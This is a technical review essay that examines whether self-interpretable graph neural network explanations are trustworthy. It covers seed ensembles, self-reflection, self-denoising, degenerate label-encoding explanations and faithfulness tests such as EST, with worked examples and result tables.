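CastX checks whether an edge's effect persists when the graph changes slightly. Another way to look for spurious edges is to repeat the extraction and see whether the same edges reappear. One can train a second model and compare its explanation with the first model's, or feed an explanation back into the extractor that produced it. Neither check needs ground-truth edges, recorded environments or an expert.

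### Training again with a different seed

A random seed sets a network's initial parameters and the order in which it receives the training graphs. It carries no information about chemistry, so two self-interpretable GNNs that differ only in their seeds should explain a molecule in the same way, but often they do not. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attribute the disagreement to redundancy, which arises because the limit on the subgraph is too weak to exclude edges that the prediction does not need.

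In the earlier example of a House on a Ladder, the objective does not determine which edges fill four of the ten places in the budget. If the Ladder has ten rungs and each training run fills these places at random from the 29 edges outside the House, two runs share on average about half an edge among the four. Each run has an edge AUC of 0.93. When the scores of five runs are averaged, the House edges stay at 1 and the others average 0.14, so the edge AUC rises almost to 1. Real extractors score an edge from its node vectors instead of choosing at random, so averaging should help them less.

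Redundant edges are difficult to eliminate even with a stricter limit, and Tai and colleagues give two reasons in their 2026 paper. First, graphs in the same dataset differ too much for one limit to suit them all. Second, researchers tend to choose the strength of the penalty by validation accuracy. Accuracy barely changes while a penalty removes only redundant edges, so it gives them little reason to prefer a strict penalty to a weak one.

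The 2025 paper therefore recommends an ensemble, which combines the edge scores of several independently trained models. PaperNotes' *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, an unofficial summary of a follow-up paper, lists results for SMGNN, the method that penalises size. Disagreement between seeds, on a scale where lower is better, fell from 10.4 to 5.0 on BA-2Motifs, from 16.1 to 8.6 on the molecular dataset Benzene and from 12.7 to 6.2 on Mutagenicity. Edge AUC on Benzene rose from 0.844 to 0.914. (The summary is a secondary source, so the disagreement figures need some caution.)

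Averaging alone probably explains most of the fall in disagreement. The mean of five independent scores varies less than a single score by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, and the three reductions are between 1.9 and 2.1. Averaging would reduce disagreement whether or not the remaining edges were right. The rise in edge AUC is better evidence that the ensemble removed spurious edges.

An ensemble can't correct an error that most of its members share, and its members all train on the same data. Suppose that at $b = 0.9$ three of five models give the Ladder edges 0.9 and the House edges 0.1, while the other two do the reverse. The averages are 0.58 for the Ladder and 0.42 for the House, so the ensemble ranks the Ladder, which is the shortcut, above the House. Someone who looked at the five explanations separately would at least see that the models disagree.

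### Feeding the explanation back into the extractor

Training five models adds about 400 per cent to the cost of one. Self-reflection, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, uses a single trained model. They adapted the idea from language models that review their own answers. If $F$ is the extractor and $Z^{(t)}$ the edge mask after pass $t$, the rule is

$$Z^{(t)} = F\left(G \odot Z^{(t-1)}\right) \odot Z^{(t-1)}$$

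where $Z^{(0)}$ gives every edge a weight of 1. The first pass is thus an ordinary extraction. In the second pass, the extractor receives the graph with its messages weighted by the first mask, produces new scores, and multiplies them by the old ones. After $k$ passes, the classifier predicts from the final mask. None of the parameters change.

Multiplying the scores from both passes can't by itself improve edge AUC. If an extractor gave each edge the same score on both passes, the method would square the scores, and squaring numbers between 0 and 1 preserves their order. The ranking changes only if the extractor scores edges differently on the masked graph.

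In the nitropropane example, the first pass scored C3–N at 0.85 and N–O2 at 0.80, which is the wrong order. Suppose the second pass still scores N–O2 at 0.80 but lowers C3–N to 0.50, because the mask has weakened the carbon chain next to it. Multiplying each edge's two scores gives 0.64 for N–O2 and 0.43 for C3–N, so N–O2 now ranks higher and the edge AUC rises from 0.83 to 1.

Since no factor exceeds 1, a score can never rise from one pass to the next. Cai and colleagues see this as a safeguard against giving high scores to edges that earlier passes rejected. It also means that later passes can't correct a score that is too low, so a motif edge that scores 0.2 on the first pass can't rise above 0.2.

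The safeguard seems to matter in practice. In a variant that replaced the old scores with the new ones instead of multiplying them, edge AUC and accuracy stayed flat or gradually declined over the passes.

### Results on Spurious-Motif

Cai and colleagues applied two passes to GSAT with three underlying networks: GIN, PNA and a third called LE. The table shows edge AUC:

| Network | $b = 0.5$, GSAT | $b = 0.5$, two passes | $b = 0.7$, GSAT | $b = 0.7$, two passes | $b = 0.9$, GSAT | $b = 0.9$, two passes |
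|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.785 | 0.803 | 0.741 | 0.797 | 0.720 | 0.805 |
| LE | 0.773 | 0.794 | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.723 | 0.749 |
| PNA | 0.833 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.874 |

The largest gain was with GIN at $b = 0.9$, where edge AUC rose from 0.720 to 0.805. PNA, which had the best score at that bias, got slightly worse.

The second pass probably did not produce the whole gain for GIN. The GSAT scores for GIN are the published results of ten runs by Miao and colleagues, whereas the scores after two passes come from four models that Cai and colleagues trained. If the new models were already better on the first pass, that difference would be wrongly counted as a gain from self-reflection. Cai and colleagues also say that edge AUC stayed relatively stable from pass to pass, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 0.085. For LE, both scores appear to come from their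 own models, and the gain was between 0.02 and 0.03 at every bias. The first-pass scores of the same four GIN models would show how much the second pass added.

Accuracy with GIN hardly changed at $b = 0.9$ (44.2 per cent before and 44.0 after) or at the other biases. With LE at $b = 0.5$, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 51.7 per cent, but the standard deviation over the four runs was 7.6 points. For PNA at $b = 0.9$, Cai and colleagues report a fall from 61.4 to 55.7 per cent. This overstates the loss from self-reflection, because 61.4 is the accuracy Miao and colleagues measured for PNA without GSAT. They measured 57.0 with GSAT, so the loss is only about one point.

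With more passes, accuracy tended to peak and then decline, and the peak generally came later at higher biases. With PNA at $b = 0.9$, accuracy jumped at the fourth pass while edge AUC fell. Cai and colleagues suggest that the mask concentrates on fewer edges, which helps the classifier but disturbs the ranking of the rest.

To support this, they tracked a sample of edges and found that motif edges kept high scores while the scores of other edges fell quickly. Multiplying the scores from successive passes would produce much of that pattern by itself. An edge that scores 0.95 on every pass has a combined score of 0.81 after four passes, while one that scores 0.7 has 0.24.

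### The jump on MolHIV

The paper's biggest improvement is on MolHIV, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV replication. With GIN, the score rose from 77.6 to 96.9. A change of metric is a much more likely explanation than the one Cai and colleagues suggest, which is that self-reflection reduces reliance on spurious shortcuts.

The usual metric for MolHIV is ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one. Only about 3.5 per cent of the molecules are active, so a classifier that called every molecule inactive would be 96.5 per cent accurate but have a ROC-AUC of 50. The three networks scored between 76.8 and 79.1 before the second pass and between 96.76 and 96.88 after it, with or without further training. If the new scores are ROC-AUC, it is unlikely that three different networks would end up so close to each other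 and to the share of inactive molecules. Cai and colleagues state that they used ROC-AUC for this dataset, but they also describe the result as over 96 per cent accuracy.

The same doubt applies to the losses. With GIN, the score fell from 73.8 to 68.3 on MolBACE, which concerns inhibitors of an enzyme, and from 62.5 to 57.0 on MolBBBP, which concerns the blood–brain barrier. If the later scores are accuracies there too, neither fall necessarily means that performance got worse. MUTAG's scores can be compared directly because they are all accuracies. They were almost unchanged with GIN and fell from 90.8 to 87.3 per cent with LE.

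### A repeatable optimum need not be causal

Cai and colleagues support their method with a theorem about the objective for $k$ passes, which is to maximise the information that the final masked graph carries about the label. Every mask must respect the information limit and follow from the previous one by the rule above. By the theorem, some optimal solution has $Z^{(1)} = Z^{(2)} = \dots = Z^{(k)}$.

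To prove this, let $Z^*$ be the best mask for a single pass. The final mask of any permitted sequence is subject to the same limit, so it can't carry more information about the label than $Z^*$ does. Repeating $Z^*$ on every pass reaches that maximum, so this sequence is optimal if the extractor is flexible enough to produce it.

The argument does not depend on what causes the label, because $Z^*$ is whatever maximises the single-pass objective. In the earlier example with label errors, the Ladder carried more information about the recorded label than the House did. If there is room for only one of them, $Z^*$ selects the Ladder, and the consistent optimum selects the same Ladder $k$ times.

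The theorem also doesn't support Cai and colleagues' claim that a well-performing network must be self-consistent, because an inconsistent sequence of masks can be just as good. For instance, the first mask could keep the House and two irrelevant edges, and the second could keep only the House. If both respect the limit, the final masked graph is equally informative. Consistency does not imply quality either, since an extractor that always kept the same useless edge would be perfectly consistent.

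Nevertheless, Cai and colleagues use the theorem to design a loss for ten further epochs of training. They add the average difference between the masks to the classification loss. With two passes, an edge whose first score is $z$ and whose second score, before multiplication, is $z'$ adds

$$z - z z' = z(1-z')$$

to the loss. This is zero if the first pass rejects the edge or the second gives it full marks. A mask that scores every edge 1 on both passes would therefore cost nothing, and the new loss leaves out GSAT's information penalty, which would have discouraged that solution.

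For comparison, they also continued training with GSAT's original loss, and claim that this did not produce favourable results. Their edge AUC results are more mixed. The consistency loss did better with LE at all three biases and with GIN at the two lower ones. With PNA, the original loss did better at all three, though only marginally at $b = 0.7$. At $b = 0.9$, the original loss gave 0.823 with GIN and 0.846 with PNA, compared with 0.801 and 0.811 for the consistency loss. A filter for spurious edges should help most at this bias, because the shortcut is strongest, but the case for the consistency loss is weakest there.

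### Training for repeatable explanations

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, also train a model to repeat its explanation, but without multiplying the masks. They first train a self-interpretable GNN in the usual way. Then they freeze the encoder, which computes the node vectors, and fine-tune the extractor and the classifier with an additional loss $|M^{(1)} - M^{(2)}|$. $M^{(1)}$ is the mask for the original graph, and $M^{(2)}$ is the mask the extractor produces when given the explanation as input.

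Tai and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent. By "faithful" they mean sufficient, as defined earlier, but sufficiency does not imply self-consistency. If a GNN predicts "non-mutagenic" whenever its input contains no nitro group, the extractor can select different bonds of a harmless molecule on each pass without changing the prediction.

Self-consistency does imply sufficiency. A self-interpretable GNN predicts from its extracted subgraph, so if both passes extract the same subgraph, the classifier receives the same input and gives the same prediction. Training for self-consistency therefore improves sufficiency almost by construction, regardless of which edges the explanation contains.

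The loss also favours extreme scores, according to the analysis that PaperNotes summarises. The input to the extractor's sigmoid must lie between −0.2 and 0.2 to reproduce a score of 0.5 to within 0.05, whereas any input above 2.94 reproduces a score of 1 equally closely. The classification loss keeps the scores of important edges near 1, and the penalty for size or information determines whether the other scores settle near 0 or somewhere else.

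GAT has no such penalty. After self-consistency training on Mutagenicity, its average edge score was 99.99 per cent of the maximum, so the explanation was the whole molecule. This explanation was almost perfectly repeatable and always preserved the prediction, but edge AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.818.

Adding a size penalty to GAT raised edge AUC to 0.983, but the penalty presumably turns GAT into SMGNN. GAT with both the size penalty and self-consistency training has exactly the same results as SMGNN with self-consistency training on every dataset and measure.

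With a suitable penalty, the training reduced the distance between the two masks from 16.9 to 1.8 per cent for SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, according to PaperNotes. Disagreement between seeds fell from 10.4 to 3.5, a larger reduction than the ensemble's, with about a fifth of the compute. On Benzene, edge AUC rose from 0.844 to 0.901, slightly below the ensemble's 0.914, and combining the two methods gave 0.922.

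### Discounting the edges that change

Self-denoising, which Tai and colleagues proposed in May 2026, needs no retraining. It compares the scores from two passes and reduces the first score of an edge in proportion to the change:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\ (1 - \eta\,\Delta s)\,m^{(1)}\right), \qquad \Delta s = \left|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the two scores, $\Delta s$ is the instability and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. The method takes one extra pass, which adds 4 to 6 per cent to the running time.

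Suppose an important edge has a score of 0.6 and an instability of 0.05, while an unimportant edge has a score of 0.7 and an instability of 0.4. The first pass ranks them in the wrong order. The correction reverses the order if

$$\eta > \frac{0.7 - 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.4 - 0.6 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.10}{0.25} = 0.4$$

At $\eta = 0.4$ both edges score 0.588. At $\eta = 1$ the important edge scores 0.57 and the unimportant one 0.42. If the important edge were the less stable one, the correction would increase the error instead of fixing it.

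The formula penalises a rise in score as much as a fall, so self-denoising and self-reflection can rank edges differently. If one edge goes from 0.6 to 0.9 and another stays at 0.58, self-denoising with $\eta = 1$ reduces the first to 0.42 and ranks it below the second. Self-reflection multiplies each edge's scores, which gives 0.54 and 0.34, so the first edge stays ahead. Neither paper tests which treatment of rising scores is better.

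A strong correction can disturb the prediction as well as the ranking. To choose $\eta$, Tai and colleagues freeze everything except the classifier, train it on the corrected explanations for ten epochs, and compare validation accuracy across values of $\eta$. They report that 0.5 or 1 usually works without a search.

They tested the method on four kinds of self-interpretable GNN and four datasets. With GIN as the underlying network, edge AUC rose in all 16 cases, by up to 0.039. The scores on BA-2Motifs and the molecular dataset 3MR were already above 0.96, so the other two datasets are more informative:

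| Method | Benzene, one pass | Benzene, self-denoising | Benzene, self-consistency | Mutagenicity, one pass | Mutagenicity, self-denoising | Mutagenicity, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.818 |
| CAL | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| SMGNN | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| GSAT | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.994 |

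Self-denoising gives small but regular gains, and it avoided the collapse that self-consistency training caused for GAT on Mutagenicity. With two other underlying networks, edge AUC rose in most cases and fell slightly in a few, such as GSAT on BA-2Motifs. Applying self-denoising before an ensemble also beat the ensemble alone, which suggests that the two methods detect partly different edges.

The predictions changed little. After the classifier's extra training, accuracy with GIN rose in nearly every case, by up to 8 points, but some of that gain may come from the training itself rather than the corrected masks.

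### Why some edges are stable

To explain these results, Tai and colleagues hypothesise that edges are either signal-driven or context-driven. The extractor can classify a signal-driven edge as important or unimportant from features that do not depend on its surroundings, so its score would stay the same when the mask changes the rest of the graph. A context-driven edge has no signal of its own and is scored from the edges around it, so a high score would disappear once the mask weakens its neighbours.

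To test this, Tai and colleagues measured how much each edge's score and its neighbours' scores changed between passes. For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with a weak size penalty, the two changes correlated more strongly for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty grew, the correlation for important edges rose and could eventually exceed that for unimportant edges. They infer that a strong penalty also deprives important edges of their signals.

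This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge. The architecture causes some of the correlation, because the extractor scores each edge from its two node vectors and neighbouring edges share a node. If that node's vector changes, both scores are likely to change.

BA-2Motifs also has no obvious source for a signal independent of the surroundings, because all its nodes have the same features and an extractor can only recognise a House edge from its surroundings. A simpler explanation is that the first mask preserves those surroundings. The neighbours of a House edge are mostly other House edges with scores near 1, so the second pass receives nearly the same structure. A stray edge in the random graph has neighbours with low scores, so the mask removes the context that had raised its score. On this account, stability shows that an edge belongs to a connected group of high-scoring edges.

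### Stable shortcuts

A shortcut can also be a connected group of edges. Suppose a self-interpretable GNN trained at $b = 0.9$ relies on the base, and the extractor gives every Ladder edge a score of 0.95 and every House edge 0.30. The input to the second pass then contains an almost intact Ladder but little of the House, so the extractor might give the Ladder edges 0.94 and the House edges 0.10.

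| Edges | First pass | Second pass | After self-reflection | After self-denoising, $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| House | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Both methods still favor the Ladder and lower the House's scores further relative to it. The edge AUC is 0 before and after applying them. Retraining with other seeds would not help if the other models learned the same shortcut. Self-consistency training would not help either, because its loss is already close to zero for the Ladder edges.

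The result is right about the model, since the classifier does use the Ladder. Stability can therefore help remove edges that got into an explanation by chance or through a loose budget, many of which are probably spurious for the model. Stability gives no reason to remove an edge that is spurious for the task if the model has learned to depend on it. Relatedly, Tai and colleagues concede that some unimportant edges are self-consistent and escape the correction. PaperNotes lists the possibility of a stable but wrong explanation among the limitations of self-consistency training.

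None of the four datasets in the self-denoising paper has a planted shortcut, so its results are compatible with this limit. The Spurious-Motif results seem to contradict this limit because, with GIN, self-reflection's gain in edge AUC grew from 0.019 at $b = 0.5$ to 0.085 at $b = 0.9$, as expected if the second pass removed shortcut edges.

Even if the gain is real, another possible explanation is that self-reflection amplifies whichever structure scored higher after the first pass. An edge AUC of 0.72 means that GSAT already ranked motif edges above other edges in most comparisons. Where the House has scores near 1 and the Ladder has scores near 0.7, the mask weakens the Ladder, and the second pass may recognise it less well. Self-reflection would then improve the explanations of graphs in which the motif scored higher and worsen those in which the base did. One could check this by grouping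 the test graphs by their edge AUC after the first pass.

The unchanged accuracy of 44 per cent fits this explanation, because a classifier that had stopped relying on the base should do better on test graphs where the base is uninformative. GIN may also fail for other reasons, such as its difficulty with the larger test graphs. Edge AUC can't show whether the classifier still relies on the base, because it counts every edge outside the motif as equally wrong, whether or not the classifier depends on it.

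### An experiment with two bases

A modified Spurious-Motif dataset could separate the redundant edges from the shortcut edges. Each graph would contain a motif and two bases of about the same size. The type of one base would match the label with probability 0.9, while the type of the other, drawn from a different set of shapes, would be independent of the label. A second version of the dataset would swap the two sets of shapes, so that a difference between the bases could not be due to their shapes.

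After training GSAT on these graphs, one would first replace the correlated base while keeping the rest of the graph fixed. If the prediction changes, the classifier relies on that base for that graph. One would then run self-reflection or self-denoising on these graphs and, among edges that had similar scores after the first pass, compare how far the edges of each base fall in the ranking.

If stability detects only redundancy, the second pass should remove the edges of the independent base and keep those of the correlated base. If it removes both equally, it is also removing edges that the classifier was using. The next test is then to replace the correlated base again and let the classifier predict from the newly filtered graph. If the prediction still changes with the base, that would mean the model still uses a shortcut that the explanation no longer shows.

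## Checking whether the model uses the subgraph it shows

In a self-interpretable GNN, the classifier receives only the extracted subgraph, but the extractor processes the whole graph before selecting it. The choice of subgraph can therefore encode the label, so the prediction can depend on parts of the graph that the explanation doesn't show.

### Passing on the label through the selection

Suppose that half the molecules in a dataset are mutagenic, that these are exactly the ones with a nitro group, and that every molecule contains both C–C and C–H bonds. A model could work like this:

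| Molecule | Extractor selects | Classifier answers |
|---|---|---|
| with a nitro group | one C–C bond | "mutagenic" |
| without a nitro group | one C–H bond | "non-mutagenic" |

The model classifies every molecule correctly, but its explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a C–C bond, which every harmless molecule also has. The nitro group never appears in an explanation. Removing the selected C–C bond doesn't change the prediction as long as the extractor can select another one, so the bond is spurious for the model as well as for the task.

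The usual objective does not discourage the model from encoding the label in its choice of edges. The presence of a C–C bond gives no information about the label, but whether the model selects that bond gives the full bit. The selection also reveals only one bit about the molecule, the minimum for any subgraph that determines the label, so a limit on information can't exclude this solution. A limit on size favours it, because one bond is smaller than a nitro group.

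### When a degenerate explanation is optimal

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, call an explanation degenerate if it encodes the label but is unrelated to how the model infers it. They formalise the idea with an anchor set, which contains one node $z_y$ for each class $y$. All of these nodes occur in every graph, so their presence can't distinguish the classes. If $\phi(G)$ is the true label, the degenerate model consists of the extractor $e$ and the classifier $g$ with

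$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

Their theorem assumes that a fixed rule determines the label and that the extractor gives each node one of only two scores, for "relevant" and "irrelevant". Under these assumptions, the degenerate model reaches the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT, CAL, SMGNN and two relatives of GSAT. (The analysis uses node scores but also applies to edges.)

The proof covers each part of the loss. The predictions are perfect, so the classification loss is zero. SMGNN's size penalty is the smallest possible for a nonempty explanation, because the model selects a single node. GSAT's penalty comes only from the selected node, which adds 0.36 at the default $r = 0.7$. CAL's classifier for the unselected part of the graph can output a uniform guess for every input, which makes CAL's additional loss terms zero too.

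A correct explanation can have a larger penalty. GSAT's penalty for a House with five nodes is 1.78, five times its penalty for the single node. A second theorem covers anchors that are whole subgraphs and need not occur in every graph. By this theorem, if the degenerate explanation is no larger than the correct one, its loss is no higher.

For GSAT, however, the proof assumes the classifier can compare the scores themselves. If GSAT instead randomly keeps or fully removes each node, both anchors of a two-class problem remain in 70 per cent of draws, and in those draws the classifier can't tell which one the extractor chose. With equally common classes, the average loss is then 0.7 bits instead of zero. Random removal makes a single-node code less attractive, although a code using several nodes would be easier to read.

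The theorem also does not imply that training will find a degenerate solution. If training does find one, which anchor node stands for which class is arbitrary, because swapping the two nodes in both the extractor and the classifier leaves every prediction unchanged. Retraining with different seeds, as described in the previous section, could reveal the code if the resulting models assign the nodes to different classes.

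### Tests that miss a degenerate explanation

To test for this problem, Azzolin and colleagues built RBGV, a dataset of 5,000 graphs with red and blue nodes, labeled by whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Each graph also has one green node and one violet node, neither with any edges. A degenerate model can select the green node when there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise.

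Consider its explanation for a graph with three red and two blue nodes, which is the green node. The usual tests give these results:

- **Fidelity−** keeps only the green node. The counts are now zero and zero, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction does not change. The explanation appears sufficient.
- **Robust Fidelity−** removes random edges outside the explanation. The model counts nodes, so this has no effect either.
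- **Fidelity+** removes the green node. The extractor can no longer send its signal, and the classifier becomes uncertain. The green node appears necessary.

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which allows any graph between the explanation $R$ and the full graph $G$:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions, and a high value means the explanation is not sufficient. In the example, removing two red nodes leaves one red and two blue. The extractor now selects violet and the prediction flips, even though the green node is still there. Trying every intermediate graph would take too long, so in practice EST takes the largest change among a fixed number of them.

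A developer who controls training can also produce degenerate explanations deliberately, for instance to conceal that a model relies on a protected attribute. Models with explanations known to be degenerate make a useful benchmark, because a good test should reject as many of these explanations as possible. Azzolin and colleagues compared tests on three architectures and four datasets, allowing up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. SST2P contains sentences labelled by sentiment, each with one comma and one full stop as isolated nodes, and MNISTsp contains graphs made from images of digits. The table shows the percentage of explanations rejected for GSAT:

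| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− | Swapping the remainder | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| SST2P | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| MNISTsp | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

EST was the only one of these tests to do well on all four datasets. The test that replaces the remainder of the graph with that of another graph did slightly better than EST on MUTAG but rejected almost nothing on RBGV. This is surprising because a remainder with the opposite majority should flip the prediction.

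EST still missed half of the degenerate explanations on RBGV, perhaps because a random search rarely reverses a clear majority. Suppose a graph has 40 blue and 20 red nodes, and the search keeps each node with probability one half. Blue loses its majority in about 0.7 per cent of draws, so 50 draws include such a case only 29 per cent of the time, although deleting any 20 blue nodes would remove the majority. With a larger budget, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65 per cent, while the other tests either did not improve or levelled off at around 17 per cent.

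A test that rejected every explanation would score 100 per cent on this benchmark, so false alarms matter too. Azzolin and colleagues report that EST accepted some complete explanations that the swap test wrongly rejected. But they concede that EST can reject a good explanation when the altered graph is unlike the training data. They accept this risk because they consider trusting a misleading explanation to be worse.

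EST misses two other problems. It does not detect redundancy, so an explanation that consists of the whole graph always passes. It also only removes parts of the graph, so it can't reveal that a prediction depends on something being absent. In the earlier example, no part of a harmless molecule contains a nitro group, so the prediction stays "non-mutagenic" in every altered graph and the meaningless C–H bond passes as an explanation.

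### Degenerate explanations after ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their normal losses, choosing settings that favour small explanations. They examined examples and calculated how many explanations each test rejected:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Highlighted in the examples | EST | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, DIR | 98.0% | green and violet nodes | 70.2% | 27.7% | 30.3% |
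| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9% | green and violet nodes | 86.8% | 54.1% | 77.6% |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 86.8% | background | 99.5% | 68.9% | 95.5% |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 94.7% | the digit | 2.4% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| SST2P, DIR | 82.5% | punctuation and stop words | 49.5% | 37.8% | 14.4% |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83.0% | emotional words | 4.3% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| SST2P, GSAT | 84.0% | the whole sentence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MUTAG, GSAT | 80.6% | single atoms | 64.5% | 50.7% | 36.8% |
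| MUTAG, SMGNN | 77.9% | single atoms | 75.2% | 61.9% | 50.3% |

Several models thus gave explanations that could not account for their accuracy, though nobody had intended this. Fidelity− accepted nearly three quarters of DIR's explanations on RBGV, and robust Fidelity− accepted 86 per cent of them on SST2P. The rejection rate of Fidelity− also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 45 points for SMGNN on RBGV.

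The settings probably contributed to these failures. On RBGV, Azzolin and colleagues reduced the share of nodes that DIR selects from 50 to 1 per cent, which leaves too few to show whether red or blue has the majority. DIR could then be accurate only if its selection encoded the answer. Tightening the budget helps keep out redundant edges, but tightening it too far can lead the extractor to encode the answer this way.

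A high rejection rate does not prove that explanations are degenerate. On MUTAG, the highlighted atoms were only weakly related to the label, but EST would also reject an explanation that showed only half of the relevant group. In either case, something outside the explanation affects the prediction, unless the altered molecule is too different from the model's training data.

### Soft masks and sampled subgraphs

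Self-interpretable GNNs have another weakness even when the extractor does not use a code. The edge scores are supposed to describe a distribution of subgraphs, but the classifier usually predicts from a single graph weighted by the scores. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, compare this soft mask with the average prediction over subgraphs drawn from the distribution:

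$$F(\alpha;G) = \sum_{G_c \subseteq G} f(G_c) \prod_{e \in G_c} \alpha_e \prod_{e \notin G_c} (1-\alpha_e)$$

where $\alpha_e$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$ and $f$ is the classifier. They call $F$ the subgraph multilinear extension.

The soft mask and sampling give different results in the toy GNN for nitropropane. If each N–O bond has a score of 0.5, the soft mask gives $s = 1$ and a predicted probability of 0.27. Sampling keeps neither bond in a quarter of draws, one in half and both in a quarter. The predicted probabilities for these cases are 0.007, 0.27 and 0.95, and their average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.37.

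The average is also useful for explanations because its slope with respect to $\alpha_e$ is the mean effect of adding edge $e$ to a random subgraph. For one N–O bond, that slope is 0.47, while the slope under the soft mask is 0.79. The soft mask's slope therefore does not measure the bond's average effect.

Chen and colleagues state that the two predictions agree only for a linear classifier, and prove that even a linear GNN fails this condition if it has more than one layer. It fails because a message can travel along the same edge twice. If the edge has a score of 0.5, a soft mask multiplies such a message by 0.25, but the edge is present in half of the sampled graphs, so the average factor is 0.5.

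Chen and colleagues measure the consequences with counterfactual fidelity, which requires a model's predictions for two graphs to differ by at least $\epsilon\delta$ whenever the graphs' true label probabilities differ by at least $\delta$. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee a meaningful explanation, because the definition does not involve the subgraph. For example, the model that selects a C–C or C–H bond as a code predicts every label correctly and meets the requirement with $\epsilon = 1$.

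Their practical estimate does involve the explanation. It replaces the learned mask with random masks with a similar distribution of scores and measures the average change in the prediction. A low value means the prediction hardly depends on which edges the explanation emphasises. A high value is harder to interpret, since random scores would also disrupt a code. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's value was two to three times lower than the value for simulated averaging over sampled subgraphs. In the benchmark of known degenerate explanations, a test based on this measure rejected between 5 and 95 per cent of them, depending on the dataset and model.

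### GMT and its results

Chen and colleagues' own model, GMT, has two versions. GMT-lin applies the mask in only one layer, which makes the prediction closer to linear in the scores. GMT-sam draws several subgraphs and averages the predictions. After training, GMT-sam freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier that needs only one prediction per graph. The table shows edge AUC on Spurious-Motif:

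| Network and method | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, GSAT | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.653 |
| GIN, GMT-lin | 0.761 | 0.765 | 0.806 |
| GIN, GMT-sam | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.735 |
| PNA, GSAT | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.807 |
| PNA, GMT-lin | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| PNA, GMT-sam | 0.883 | 0.866 | 0.853 |

Both versions beat GSAT in every column, but Chen and colleagues report lower GSAT scores than Miao and colleagues published. With PNA, the published GSAT scores at $b = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$ are higher than GMT-sam's. The advantage with GIN is more convincing, especially at the two lower biases.

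GMT-sam also raised GIN's accuracy at $b = 0.5$ to 60.1 per cent, from 47.5 per cent with GSAT. The whole gain came from retraining the classifier, since GMT-sam scored 46.9 per cent before that step. Retraining GSAT's classifier in the same way did not help at this bias. Chen and colleagues conclude that GMT-sam's extractor had already removed the spurious signals. However, the accuracy does not show whether the retrained classifier uses the content of the subgraph or treats the extractor's selection as a code for the label.

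Neither version prevents degenerate explanations. Azzolin and colleagues' theorem covers GMT-lin, and GMT-sam's extractor could still select a C–C bond to signal "mutagenic". GMT-lin's unmasked layers also pass messages along all the edges, so its prediction can depend on edges that the explanation leaves out.

### Faithfulness scores that disagree

A faithfulness score measures how a prediction responds to some alteration of the graph, and its value depends on which alterations it allows. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, compared two versions of a sufficiency score. One removed random edges outside the explanation, and the other could also replace the remainder of the graph with another graph's. They applied both to GSAT, CIGA and LECI, another model designed to find invariant subgraphs. Scores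 run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| Test graphs | Alterations | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like the training data | removal and replacement | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| like the training data | removal only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| from a shifted distribution | removal and replacement | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| from a shifted distribution | removal only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

The best model changes with the alteration in both settings. The top two models differ by only two or three points, which is within or close to the variation between runs, so these reversals could be partly due to chance. The stronger result is a proof that, for some models and graphs, choosing different alterations can change the score by its full range. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher states the alterations, just as it is when the publisher doesn't say whether an edge was deleted or its message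 suppressed.

Some necessity scores also fail to penalise edges that are spurious for the model. Suppose an explanation contains two important edges, and its score is computed by removing each of its edges with probability 0.1. The chance of removing at least one important edge is 19 per cent whether the explanation has two edges or 20, so adding 18 spurious edges does not lower the score. Azzolin and colleagues prove that Fidelity+, robust Fidelity+ and the probability of necessity have this flaw.

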